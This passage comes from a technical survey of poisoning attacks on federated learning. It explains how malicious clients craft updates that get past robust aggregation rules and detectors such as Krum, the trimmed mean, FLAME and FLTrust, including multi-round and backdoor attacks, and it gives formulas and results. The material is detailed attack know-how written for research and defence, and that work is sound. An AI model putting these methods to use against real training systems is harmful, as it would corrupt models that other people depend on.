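They take z₁ from the formula in A Little Is Enough and set z₂ to 1.5, so the attacker only has to choose the few parameters. They borrow the method for choosing them from network pruning, which removes as many weights as possible without ruining a network's accuracy and so leaves the weights on which the network depends most. Their pruning algorithm, FORCE, needs only a small amount of data, which the malicious clients have. They add the biases and batch-normalisation parameters, which pruning methods usually leave alone because networks are so sensitive to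 them. In the better version of the attack, they also take no more than a quarter of the final fully connected layer, where large shifts are easier to detect. They aim to select about half a per cent of the network's 700,000 parameters, or some 3,500.

With 5 of 25 clients malicious, the formula gives z₁ = 0.25. If all parameters had the same standard deviation σ, moving 0.5 per cent of them by 1.5σ would lengthen the perturbation by only 8 per cent, from 0.25σ to 0.27σ, while moving all of them that far would make it six times as long. When Özfatura and colleagues moved all the parameters by 1.5 standard deviations, Multi-Krum rejected every malicious update and the model kept an accuracy of 87.4 per cent.

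They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20 image network and 25 clients, which held similar data and sent running averages of their gradients. In the table, the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, and centred clipping shortens any update that lies too far from the previous round's result. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Rule | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Hybrid, fixed z₁ | Hybrid, searched z₁ |
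|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 89.2 | 55.8 | 61.6 | 55.1 | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| Bulyan | 87.6 | 47.1 | 67.2 | 41.1 | 31.3 | 37.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 87.8 | 72.8 | 42.9 | 47.5 | 39.5 | 33.9 |
| Median | 88.0 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 47.6 | 35.7 | 47.7 |
| Geometric median | 88.2 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 49.4 | 42.7 | 39.5 |
| Centred clipping | 87.4 | 80.7 | 40.3 | 55.5 | 33.9 | 39.3 |

The version with a fixed z₁ needs no search during training, yet it did more damage than both line searches against all six rules. The gain is about 39 points against Multi-Krum, but only 3 to 6 points against the trimmed mean and the geometric median, which is less than the variation between runs. Min-Max was stronger against GAS, a defence that splits each update into pieces and checks them separately, when the server used Krum on the pieces. It left 47.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.5 for the fixed-z₁ version.

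Özfatura and colleagues recorded the scaling factors that Min-Max and Min-Sum found against the trimmed mean, and on average these were much larger than 0.25. The hybrid attack therefore probably did more harm with a shorter vector, which is good evidence that it matters which parameters the attacker moves. Choosing them by pruning rather than at random helped only when the attacker picked very few parameters. When the selection was fairly large, a random one did as well or better.

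The attack is also fast to compute. With 25 clients, computing one round's malicious update took 0.47 milliseconds on a graphics card, the same as A Little Is Enough. Min-Max and Min-Sum took more than 30 milliseconds because they compare all pairs of clients. The attacker has to prepare the selection beforehand.

In the last column of the table, the attacker keeps z₂ at 1.5 and searches for z₁ in every round, under a limit close to Min-Sum's. With no parameters selected, this is nearly Min-Sum. The paper says that selecting all of them gives Min-Sum, but z₁ then drops out of the formula. The search can weaken the attack when clients hold different data, because the sensitive parameters then often have a large spread. Shifting them by 1.5 standard deviations uses up most of the permitted distance and leaves little for the other parameters. Against the median, this version left 49.0 per cent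 accuracy, compared with 26.1 for Min-Sum. The fixed version did not have this problem and reduced accuracy to 22.9 per cent.

### Copying one honest client

An attacker can also copy an honest client's update instead of designing one. In the original mimic attack by Karimireddy and colleagues, all the malicious clients choose one honest client and send exact copies of its update every round. The attacker only has to choose which of the n − m honest clients to copy. Any of them will do, although the paper also suggests an empirical rule for choosing. The copying itself needs no calculation. A server cannot reject the copies based on their content without also rejecting the honest client's own update.

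The harm comes from giving one client's data far too much weight. Suppose ten honest clients send +1 and ten send −1, so the honest average is 0. If five malicious clients copy one of the clients that sent +1, the server receives fifteen values of +1 and ten of −1. The plain average moves only to 0.2, but the median outputs 1. Krum also outputs 1, because it picks the value with the lowest score and, counting 18 neighbours, it scores each +1 at 16 and each −1 at 36.

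Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with these numbers of clients. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | Clients with similar data | Clients with different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Median | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 |

Copying one client has almost no effect when clients hold similar data, but when their data differ, the plain average does better under this attack than every robust rule. Some of this gap exists even without malicious clients. In that case, with some digits much rarer than others, Krum reached 89.9 per cent accuracy, the median 80.4 and the plain average 98.8. To address this, Karimireddy and colleagues propose averaging the updates in small random groups before aggregating them.

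Unlike Min-Max or Min-Sum, mimicry cannot produce an update more extreme than a real one, so its strength depends entirely on how the honest clients differ. The attacker must also see the chosen client's update. An attacker with partial knowledge could copy an honest update computed on its own clients' data, but this would exaggerate the influence of that data instead.

### Hiding in a dense group

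Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, combine a line search with mimicry's idea of siding with some honest clients against the rest. They plotted the updates of clients with different data and found a dense group to one side of the honest average, which they call gradient skew. The plots alone are weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, the non-linear method that flattens the updates into two dimensions can misplace the average relative to the points. But an attack built on gradient skew works well, which makes the idea more credible.

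The STRIKE attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker looks for the dense group of honest updates. In a skewed distribution, the median usually lies between the average and the most crowded part, so the attacker subtracts the average of the honest updates from their coordinate-wise median and measures how far each honest update lies in the resulting direction. The n − 2m updates that lie farthest in that direction form the group S.

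In the second stage the attacker places the malicious updates. Ideally it would choose m separate vectors so that their average with the group lies as far as possible from the honest average g. Liu and colleagues consider this problem too complex and restrict all the malicious updates to one line:

uⱼ = aⱼ + α · sign(aⱼ − gⱼ) · σⱼ

Here a is the average of the group and σⱼ is the standard deviation within it. The one remaining number is α. The attacker takes the largest α at which u stays within the Min-Max limit, applied to the group alone. (The reduced problem in the paper has sign(aⱼ) instead, which would push values away from zero. This seems to be a misprint.)

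The group and the malicious clients together total n − m, the number of honest clients a server expects. If the attack succeeds, the server treats the m honest clients outside the group as the malicious ones.

In the earlier example, the seven honest values are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0. Their average is 0.9 and their median is 0.8, so the dense side is the lower one. With two malicious clients, the group consists of the five lowest values. Their average is 0.62, and the limit lets the malicious value go down to 0.2. If the server keeps seven of the nine updates, Multi-Krum discards 1.2 and 2.0 and outputs 0.5. Min-Max would also send 0.2 if it pushed down. If it pushed up, it would send 2.0, and Multi-Krum would discard two of the three values at 2.0 and output 0.9, the honest average. In one dimension, STRIKE gains only by choosing the right side, but it makes that choice separately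 for every parameter.

Liu and colleagues compared STRIKE with six older attacks, including Min-Max, Min-Sum and mimic. Each cell below gives the test accuracy in per cent, first under STRIKE and then under whichever older attack was most damaging. ImageNet-12 is a small subset of a large photograph collection. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed the divide-and-conquer defence.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-12 | FEMNIST |
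|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 42.9, 47.6 | 27.2, 52.7 | 22.1, 62.1 |
| Median | 48.3, 49.2 | 43.0, 51.4 | 55.2, 58.4 |
| Geometric median | 52.9, 53.6 | 43.3, 59.7 | 39.4, 66.2 |
| Divide-and-conquer | 59.2, 60.8 | 53.4, 59.8 | 17.6, 75.4 |

Most of the gains on CIFAR-10 are too small to be meaningful, while some on FEMNIST are very large. Liu and colleagues suggest that updates are more skewed on FEMNIST and ImageNet-12. Consistent with this, STRIKE's lead shrank as they made the clients' data more similar. Mimic also relies on differences between clients, but on FEMNIST it left accuracy above 80 per cent under three of these four rules, so such differences alone do not make copying effective.

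STRIKE needs little more computation than Min-Max. The extra work is one median, one average and a projection for each honest client, and the attacker then compares distances only within the dense group. The attacker needs the honest updates to find this group.

### Training a harmful update

All these attacks restrict the update to a simple form. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) instead lets all d numbers in the update vary and finds them by gradient descent. The attacker optimises the loss of its own model and ignores the server's aggregation rule until the end, so the rule's lack of usable gradients is not a problem.

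1. The attacker predicts the next honest model by extending the recent trend of the models that the server has sent out.
2. Starting from that prediction, it trains a model on its own clients' data to give wrong answers. For each example the loss is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any wrong class, or zero if the model is already wrong. A penalty keeps the model close to the prediction. Training stops when accuracy falls to the level of random guessing.
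3. The attacker measures how far its own clients' honest updates lie from the predicted average update. If the malicious update lies farther away than the farthest of them, the attacker shortens its deviation to that distance.

The last step uses the same limit as Min-Sum. The two attacks differ in their starting average and their direction, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of whether a trained direction is better than a prescribed one.

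Zhang and colleagues made that comparison with 20 per cent malicious clients, none of which had access to the honest updates. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy lost on CIFAR-10.

| Rule | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Trained update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 25.4 | 48.3 | 56.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 45.5 | 48.9 | 53.4 |
| Bulyan | 48.9 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 53.3 | 22.0 | 57.8 |
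| Median | 51.2 | 56.7 | 51.4 |
| Divide-and-conquer | 5.2 | 4.1 | 9.8 |

The trained update beat both line searches in 20 of the 24 tested combinations of dataset and rule. On CIFAR-10 it led the better of the two by 3 to 8 points, except against the median, where Min-Sum did better. Some leads were larger on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where the trained update removed 36.9 per cent of Krum's accuracy and Min-Sum removed 18.8. Training a network in every round takes a lot of computation for a gain that is often only a few points, but an attacker who already runs several clients probably has enough computing power to do it.

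The attack's strength also depends on the prediction in the first step. The attack was consistently weaker when Zhang and colleagues started from the current model instead, and averaging the malicious clients' honest models worked poorly when there were few such clients. But the prediction extends a trend that the attack has already changed in earlier rounds, so it may drift away from what honest training would have produced.

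The same method can cause a chosen loss of accuracy if the attacker changes the stopping point. The attacker trains a model to the desired accuracy and works out what its clients must send for the average to equal that model. A small loss is harder for an operator to notice than a collapse. In tests with planned losses of 2.5, 5 and 10 per cent, the actual loss was within one percentage point of the plan in 22 of 27 cases.

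### Better directions or more knowledge

An attack may look stronger because it aims better, because it knows more, or because the server lets it send a longer vector. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, give useful figures on this, although the title is misleading. Their attacks learn a single scaling factor γ by a halving search. The direction is fixed, and against centred clipping it is the inverse sign:

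u = b − γ · sign(b)

where b is an honest gradient. In their version, the server shortens every update longer than a threshold τ, and the attacker takes the largest γ at which u is still within the threshold. (The printed algorithm has the same slip in its step sizes as the one by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr.)

The figures below are for 10 per cent malicious clients and τ = 10, with the 2019 attack by Fang and colleagues for comparison. In each cell, the first accuracy is for an attacker who sees the honest gradients and the second for one who does not.

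| Dataset | No attack | 2019 attack | Inverse sign, up to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 84 | 65, 69 | 58, 62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66 | 65, 66 | 11, 14 |
| FEMNIST | 92 | 65, 80 | 9, 12 |

The newer attack gained only three or four points from seeing the honest gradients, while the two attacks differed by as much as 68 points. That difference probably comes more from the length of the malicious updates than from their direction, since the older attack also pushes against the signs of the honest updates. A fixed threshold of 10 allows malicious updates to be much longer than honest ones when the honest gradients are short. When Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1, even 20 per cent malicious clients reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST only from 81 to 79 per cent, but the CIFAR-10 model learned almost nothing even without an attack.

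Clipping shortens an update but doesn't change its direction, so direction matters too. On Fashion-MNIST with 20 per cent malicious clients, an attacker who knew the clipping threshold was 10 reduced accuracy to 40 per cent, while one who wrongly assumed it was 100 reduced accuracy to 11 per cent. After clipping, the oversized update probably contained hardly any of the honest gradient b. Özfatura and colleagues found a similar effect with A Little Is Enough, where raising z from 0.25 to 1 reduced accuracy from 82 to 50 per cent even though it took the perturbation past the clipping threshold.

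Knowing other clients' gradients also seems to matter little for the hybrid sparse attack. Özfatura and colleagues found that malicious clients using only their own gradients produced attacks as strong as those based on every client's gradients, and sometimes stronger.

STRIKE's results are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues let it use all the honest gradients but describe Min-Max and Min-Sum as partial-knowledge attacks. If they ran Min-Max and Min-Sum that way, some of STRIKE's lead on FEMNIST may come from using gradients from more clients. This is plausible, since full knowledge also made the tailored attack on Krum far more damaging on FEMNIST. A fair test would give every attack the same honest updates and the same distance from the average. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to this, and it suggests that a better direction usually helps, but often changes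 the result less than the choice between Min-Max and Min-Sum does.

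## Attacks that act across many training rounds

Most of the attacks so far treat each round separately, so their effects on the model in different rounds may partly cancel. A weaker attack that pushes the model in the same direction every round can do more damage by the end of training.

### Why pushes cancel or accumulate

Suppose the best value of some parameter is 0, and in every round the honest clients move it 1 per cent of the way back to 0. An attacker adds a push of their own in each round. After 500 rounds, the parameter has moved this far:

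| Push in each round | Distance from the best value |
|---|---|
| 1, with alternating signs | 0.5 |
| 1, with a random sign each time | typically about 7 |
| 0.1, always with the same sign | about 10 |

The first attacker pushes ten times as hard as the third but moves the parameter only a twentieth as far. The third attacker's constant push stops moving the parameter at 10, where the honest clients' correction of 1 per cent equals the push of 0.1. If the honest clients corrected only 0.1 per cent in each round, the constant push would eventually reach 100, but the random push would reach only about 22. Pushing constantly in one direction therefore helps the attacker most on parameters that only weakly affect the loss.

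Xie, Fang and Gong measured how often real attacks change direction. They trained a network on MNIST with the trimmed mean and counted the parameters whose malicious update changed sign from the previous round. With the 2019 attack by Fang and colleagues, about 10 per cent of the signs flipped in each of roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. Later the rate rose above 40 per cent and the model recovered. If flips are random, the malicious update to a parameter keeps its sign for an average of ten rounds at a 10 per cent rate, and two and a half rounds at 40 per cent.

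The flipping may be partly a result of the recovery, because this attack opposes the honest movement, which is mostly noise once training has nearly converged. But an attack with a fixed direction would have kept pushing the model that way.

### Pulling the model towards a random one

The simplest way to keep a direction is to aim at a fixed target. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, choose a base model x′ with random parameters, which does no better than guessing, and try to make the final model resemble it:

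minimise ‖x_T − x′‖ over all malicious updates in all rounds

Clients here send changes to the model, which the server aggregates, multiplies by its learning rate and adds. In round t every malicious client sends

u = λ(x′ − xₜ)

The attacker needs only the current model xₜ, which the server sends to every client it selects. The attack requires no data and no knowledge of the aggregation rule or learning rate. The attacker can therefore run fake clients in phone emulators on a single computer, which is much cheaper than taking over real phones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places this attack at the simplest end of a range of attacks ordered by impact and cost.

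Cao and Gong tested the attack with 1,000 genuine clients and a λ of one million. Under plain averaging, ten fake clients were enough to reduce the model to guessing on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Purchase. But this result is little evidence that the attack pulls the model towards x′, because the model overshoots it. With 100 fake clients and a server learning rate of 0.01, each round moves the model about 909 times its distance to x′ and leaves it some 900 times farther away on the other side, so the parameters explode.

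The trimmed mean is a better test because it discards such values and shifts only as far as the honest updates allow. On Purchase, 100 fake clients lowered accuracy by 32 per cent and 250 lowered it by 49 per cent. With 100 fake clients, two simpler attacks that used the same knowledge (sending random noise and sending the reverse of the model's last change) lowered it by at most 4 per cent. Any λ from 1 upwards worked about equally well, so the attacker did not have to search for a value. Clipping long updates before taking the trimmed mean helped only partly. On Fashion-MNIST, the best clipping threshold left 68 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 85 per cent without attack or clipping, and lower thresholds harmed honest training.

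The attack has two weaknesses. A vector multiplied by a million is easy to detect with a rule that rejects whole updates. The attack also stops pulling once the model reaches x′, and a model near x′ may still be useful. Xie, Fang and Gong found that more than 35 per cent of the attack's signs flipped in every round, and attributed its weak effect to cancellation. But with a fixed target, a sign flips only when a parameter crosses its value in x′. Many parameters had therefore probably reached those values and were fluctuating around them, while the rest of the network still learned the task. In a test on Purchase, this attack left the final model closer to its starting point than any other attack did under the median, the trimmed mean or clipping.

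### One random direction for the whole run

PoisonedFL, the attack that Xie, Fang and Gong propose, has no target at which to stop. The attacker draws the vector s of random signs once, before training, and keeps it for the whole run. Xie, Fang and Gong replace the multi-round problem with one problem per round, which is to make the server's output as long as possible while its signs match s. The attacker cannot solve even that exactly without knowing the rule or the honest updates, so every malicious client sends

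u = c‖Δ‖ (v ⊙ s)

where Δ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁ is the model's last change, v is a vector of non-negative magnitudes with length 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Only v and the factor c, along with the length of Δ, vary during the run.

The attacker chooses v so that the malicious update is large for the same parameters as the honest ones. If u′ is the malicious update from the previous round, they calculate

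r = Δ − (‖Δ‖/‖u′‖) u′ and v = |r|/‖r‖

The subtraction removes a rough estimate of the attack's own share of the last change and leaves an estimate of the honest share.

The factor c starts at 8, so the malicious update is eight times as long as the last change to the model. It need not stand out, because honest updates are also longer than their aggregate, in which their random errors partly cancel. To check whether the malicious updates are affecting the model, the attacker counts the parameters whose total movement over the last 50 rounds matches their sign in s. If the server had filtered out the attack, each parameter would match with probability one half. The attacker keeps c if the probability of at least that many matches occurring by chance is at most 1 per cent, and otherwise multiplies c by 0.7, to a minimum of 0.5. With a million parameters, 501,163 matches are enough, so the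 test detects even a very weak influence.

Xie, Fang and Gong tested the attack with 1,200 genuine and 240 fake clients, of which the server picked a tenth in each round. They describe this as 20 per cent fake clients, but it is one sixth of the total. Besides familiar rules, the server used five other defences:

- Norm bounding shortens long updates to the average length of the honest ones.
- FLTrust gives each client a weight according to how closely its update agrees in direction with one that the server computes from a small clean dataset.
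- FLAME groups the clients' models by direction and removes suspicious groups.
- FLCert trains separate models on separate groups of clients and lets them vote.
- FLDetector removes clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, then retrains the model with the median.

Each cell in the table gives the percentages of test examples misclassified with no attack, under Cao and Gong's attack, and under PoisonedFL, in that order.

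| Defence | MNIST | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.1, 90.0, 90.0 | 8.7, 99.2, 99.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1, 2.8, 75.3 | 11.1, 12.1, 73.6 |
| Median | 4.7, 8.7, 86.5 | 16.7, 37.3, 70.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1, 11.3, 88.7 | 8.4, 35.1, 53.9 |
| Norm bounding | 2.3, 31.0, 90.3 | 8.3, 26.0, 70.7 |
| FLTrust | 3.4, 3.4, 88.7 | 21.5, 23.5, 67.3 |
| FLAME | 2.9, 2.7, 88.6 | 12.3, 12.0, 28.1 |
| FLCert | 3.3, 6.5, 88.1 | 18.3, 34.9, 43.6 |
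| FLDetector | 4.7, 4.7, 90.0 | 16.7, 16.7, 99.4 |

On CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL raised the error to at least 80 per cent under every defence. FLAME was the most effective defence on Purchase. Against the trimmed mean on Purchase, the 2019 attack by Fang and colleagues raised the error to 70.0 per cent, more than PoisonedFL did, but Xie, Fang and Gong gave the 2019 attack access to every honest update.

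PoisonedFL can succeed even when a defence discards most of the malicious updates. On Purchase, Multi-Krum kept only about 32 per cent of them and FLAME about 44 per cent, yet at least 95 per cent of the parameters ended up shifted in the direction set by s. Changing the magnitudes adaptively did much more damage than a constant factor of 100,000 against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which can discard a client's whole update, but about the same against the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding.

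A Little Is Enough also keeps the same direction, since it always adds a multiple of the standard deviations. In the same MNIST test with median aggregation, however, it produced an error of 4.3 per cent, compared with 86.5 per cent for PoisonedFL. This gap is puzzling because, with 24 fake clients among the 144 in an average round, no attack can move the median by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation if honest values are normally distributed, and A Little Is Enough should already move it that far. A consistent direction therefore cannot fully explain the gap. Random signs may do more harm than an upward push on every parameter, or the implementations may differ in some way that the paper does not describe. Running A Little Is Enough with PoisonedFL's sign vector would help settle the question.

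### Learning a policy in simulation

An attacker who fixes the direction of the malicious updates in advance can respond to what happens during training only by changing their size. Li, Sun and Zheng instead learn a policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that lead to a higher total reward. The reward is the rise in loss after each step. Because training favours a higher total, the policy can choose an action that raises the loss only slightly now if it allows a larger rise later. For example, it might first move the model to a region where honest clients disagree more, which would leave more room for later malicious updates.

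The attacker cannot practise on the real system, so Li and colleagues build a simulated one in three stages.

1. The attacker watches how the server's model changes and uses those changes to estimate the distribution of the clients' combined data.
2. They build a simulator of the training system from that estimate.
3. They run the simulated training repeatedly until the policy has learned which updates do lasting harm, then use the policy in the real system.

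The first stage works because a gradient depends on the data used to compute it, so the models contain information about that data. Xie, Fang and Gong used the models from the first 40 rounds to construct artificial training data. Classifiers trained only on this artificial data misclassified 9.9 per cent of real MNIST test images and 24.7 per cent of Fashion-MNIST images.

Li and colleagues compress both the state that the policy receives and the action it returns. Without compression, a policy with a single layer of 256 hidden units would need 512 million weights to attack a model with a million parameters. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023), which later applied the idea to targeted attacks, takes the compression further. Its policy chooses only the settings of an otherwise fixed two-step attack, so it has just a few numbers to learn.

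Compressing the action restores some of the restrictions that a multi-round attack was meant to remove, because the policy can choose only updates that the shorter action can describe. The simulator also needs an aggregation rule, so the attacker must know or guess the real one. The policy may exploit features of the simulation that the real system lacks, and *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* acknowledges this gap.

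Li and colleagues report that their attack significantly outperforms earlier ones on real datasets, and conclude that attacks planned beyond the current round can break systems with sophisticated defences. In an earlier version, *Coordinated Attacks Against Federated Learning* (Shen, Li and Zheng, 2021), several malicious agents estimate the data and learn the policy together.

### Attackers who do not communicate

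In most of these attacks, the malicious clients must agree on what to send. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) studies the case where they cannot exchange messages. In its hypothetical scenario, malicious software spreads to many phones and runs independently on each, so there is no central computer for investigators to find and shut down. The clients still share a goal and a method because they run the same software.

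Client i first trains honestly on its own data and obtains hᵢ. It then sends

uᵢ = hᵢ − μ hᵢ/‖hᵢ‖

A second version uses the signs of hᵢ but is usually weaker. A single client cannot use the inverse standard deviation because it cannot measure how much the other clients differ. To choose μ, the client uses the model's last eight changes. For each parameter, it takes their median and adds four times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from that median. μ is the length of the resulting vector. The factor of four comes from a common statistical rule for outliers, which would allow a factor of up to about 5.2.

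The malicious clients may be more closely coordinated than they appear, depending on what hᵢ represents. Mouri and colleagues define it as the client's whole model after training, although they also call it an update. Under that definition, the formula shrinks every weight by the same percentage. All clients start the round from the same model, so the malicious ones send nearly identical vectors without communicating, and these vectors pull the global model towards zero in every round. This is close to Cao and Gong's attack with an all-zero base model and a limited step. If the program uses changes to the model instead, the attack is sign flipping with a calculated length, and the malicious clients' vectors are similar only to the extent that their data are.

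Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. SignGuard, a filter by Xu and colleagues, groups updates by their shares of positive and negative values. Accuracy losses are given in percentage points.

| Defence | XFED | Min-Max | Cao and Gong's attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
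| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

XFED, in which attackers work alone, did about as much damage to the median and the trimmed mean as the coordinated attacks did, and far more to SignGuard and FLAME. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can still do more damage, as the 2019 attack did against the trimmed mean, where it caused a loss of 21.3 points.

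PoisonedFL did far less damage in these tests than in the original ones. Under the trimmed mean on MNIST, it lowered accuracy by 14 points instead of about 87. One likely reason is that Mouri and colleagues trained for 275 rounds, while Xie, Fang and Gong trained for 6,000, which gave the attack's constant push 22 times as long to accumulate. The number of clients also seems to matter. On Purchase, where both tests ran for 500 rounds, PoisonedFL lowered accuracy under Multi-Krum by 4.7 points with 100 clients but by 41.4 points with 10,000 clients, 1 per cent of which the server sampled each round. Neither difference explains why FLAME almost completely stopped the attack even with 10,000 clients. Mouri and colleagues say that PoisonedFL is very sensitive to its settings, so they may not have found good ones.

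### What each attack needs

| Attack | Rounds considered | What the attacker uses | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Max | The current one | Some honest updates | Comparison of all pairs of those updates |
| Cao and Gong's attack | All, through a fixed target | The current model | One subtraction and one multiplication |
| PoisonedFL | All, through fixed signs, with the last 50 used to adjust the size | The models received | A few operations on vectors |
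| Li and colleagues' attack | All, through the learned policy | The models received and a simulator of the system | Many simulated runs in advance |
| XFED | The last eight, for the size only | The client's own data and the models received | Honest training and a median for each parameter |

Attacks that look at more rounds do not necessarily need more computation. Cao and Gong's attack and PoisonedFL both need less than Min-Max, because the attacker settles the long-term plan before training starts. Only the learned policy needs a large amount of computation. XFED has to store past models, but Mouri and colleagues found that keeping 180 changes instead of four lengthened a run by only 9 per cent.

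### Defences against persistent pushes

A server can look for the persistence that makes these attacks work. FLDetector instead flags inconsistent clients as malicious, and it classified every PoisonedFL client as honest. Xie, Fang and Gong therefore designed three defences against PoisonedFL, their own attack.

The first defence counts how often the signs of each client's updates change between rounds, splits the clients into two groups and removes the group with fewer changes. It works against the original attack, whose signs never change. The attacker can respond by reversing a random 8 per cent of the signs in each round and making those values tiny, so that about 15 per cent of the signs differ between consecutive rounds. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the detection rate to zero, and the attack still ruined the model. The weakness may be that the defence compares consecutive rounds. If the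 server instead compared a client's signs with that client's own long-term pattern, 92 per cent would still match. An attacker might then keep registering new fake clients, so that none has a long history.

The second looks for clients whose updates are unusually close together, as identical malicious updates are. It failed once each fake client added its own random noise, with a length about 1.2 times that of the malicious update. The attack still worked despite the noise, probably because the noise averages out over clients and rounds while the malicious update does not.

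After training finishes, the third shortens the model's total movement from its starting point to a fixed length. This lowered the error on Purchase, but the error stayed high because the movement still pointed in the wrong direction.

Limiting each client's influence within a round, as norm bounding and centred clipping do, makes a malicious push smaller but does not stop it from accumulating. A server with trustworthy data has a better chance of stopping it because it can check the direction of the updates. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust for this reason, and under it XFED reduced accuracy by less than 9 points on every dataset. However, FLTrust depends on the quality of the server's data. When 70 per cent of the server's examples came from a single class, accuracy on Purchase without an attack fell from 73.9 to 61.9 per cent, and the damage from XFED rose from 8.8 to 14.8 points.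 FLTrust also failed badly in Xie, Fang and Gong's much longer runs, where it gave malicious clients about the same average weight as honest ones. For servers without clean data, Mouri and colleagues suggest Multi-Krum if fewer than 20 per cent of clients are malicious, but it also failed in the longer runs.

Attackers can also behave honestly in some rounds to gain the server's trust. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that requires at least two clients known to be honest. The server reduces all updates to the two dimensions in which they vary most, groups them using a threshold based on the distance between the known honest clients, and keeps the group that fits those clients. A second grouping step recovers honest updates that looked unusual at first. The method does not assume a fixed number of malicious clients, but the server still checks each round separately,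 so a constant push small enough to fall within the honest group would probably pass every time.

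## Backdoors and attacks limited to poisoned data

An attacker who wants a backdoor can still send any vector, but needs errors only on a few chosen inputs. If the attacker can only poison data, their goal may be the same as before, but each update they send must be the gradient of some dataset.

### The backdoor objective

If clients send changes to the model x, a backdoor attacker can choose the update u by solving

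minimise λ·L_attack(x + u) + L_ordinary(x + u) + ρ‖u − ū‖

L_attack is the loss on the chosen inputs with the attacker's labels, and L_ordinary is the loss on normal data with the correct labels. The last term penalises distance from ū, an estimate of the average honest update. Some attacks set a fixed limit on the distance instead. The attacker can compute all three terms from its own data and the models it has received, and can minimise them with ordinary training software, without simulating the aggregation rule.

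### One malicious client among ten

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) used this objective for a single malicious client that cannot see the other clients' current updates. Ten clients with similar data trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, and the malicious one tried to make the shared model classify one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. Many researchers call this a backdoor too, although the picture contains no trigger.

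Their simplest method is boosting. The client trains on the sandal labelled as a sneaker and multiplies the resulting change by ten. The server gives each client a weight of one tenth, so the average contains the whole malicious change. The model's confidence that the sandal was a sneaker was 0.63 in round 2 and 0.99 in round 4. The round 2 figure rose to 0.82 when the attacker trained on the assumption that the other clients would repeat their previous combined update.

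A server with test data can detect this attack by measuring the model's accuracy with only that client's update applied. The boosted update failed this check in every round. In the full objective, λ boosts only the attack loss, and ū is the other clients' average update from the previous round. With this objective, the client passed the check in 10 of 15 rounds, coming within the permitted ten points of accuracy.

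To pass more often, Bhagoji and colleagues separated the two goals. Their alternating minimisation repeats two steps:

1. The client reduces the attack loss alone and boosts the resulting change.
2. Starting from there, it reduces the ordinary loss and the distance penalty, with ten steps for every step on the attack loss.

Each repetition ends by restoring the model's ordinary accuracy. The updates passed the checks in almost all rounds, but the attack took effect more slowly. Its confidence was 0.17 in round 2 and 0.88 in round 4.

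Robust rules did not stop the attacks. Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds with a boost of only 2, which was enough because Krum adopts the selected update whole. Under the median, the attack reached a confidence of about 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds without boosting. This is surprising, since one extreme value added to nine normally distributed ones moves the median by only about 0.14 standard deviations. Evidently, such small shifts are enough to change the label of a single image. The guarantees for these rules also concern average loss, which hardly rises when the model misclassifies one image.

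### A backdoor within the honest range

In the untargeted form of A Little Is Enough, every parameter moves by exactly z standard deviations. For the backdoor version, Baruch and colleagues let each parameter take any value between μⱼ − zσⱼ and μⱼ + zσⱼ. The attacker then has d numbers to choose instead of one and finds them by training a model v that starts at the average μ:

minimise α·L_attack(v) + (1 − α)·Σⱼ ((vⱼ − μⱼ)/(zσⱼ))²

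A parameter halfway to its limit adds 0.25 to the sum, while one at twice its limit adds 4. After training, the attacker moves any parameter still outside its range to the nearest limit, and all malicious clients send the result. The objective has no term for ordinary loss, because staying close to the average should keep the model accurate.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 12 malicious clients out of 51 and z = 0.2, which keeps the malicious vector closer to the honest updates than those updates usually are to one another. The trigger was a bright 5 × 5 pixel square in the top left corner, and the attacker wanted the model to assign every image containing it to class 0. In each cell below, the first figure is the accuracy on normal images and the second is the share of triggered images assigned to class 0, both in per cent.

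| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 96.0, 36.9 | 59.1, 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3, 100 | 55.6, 80.7 |
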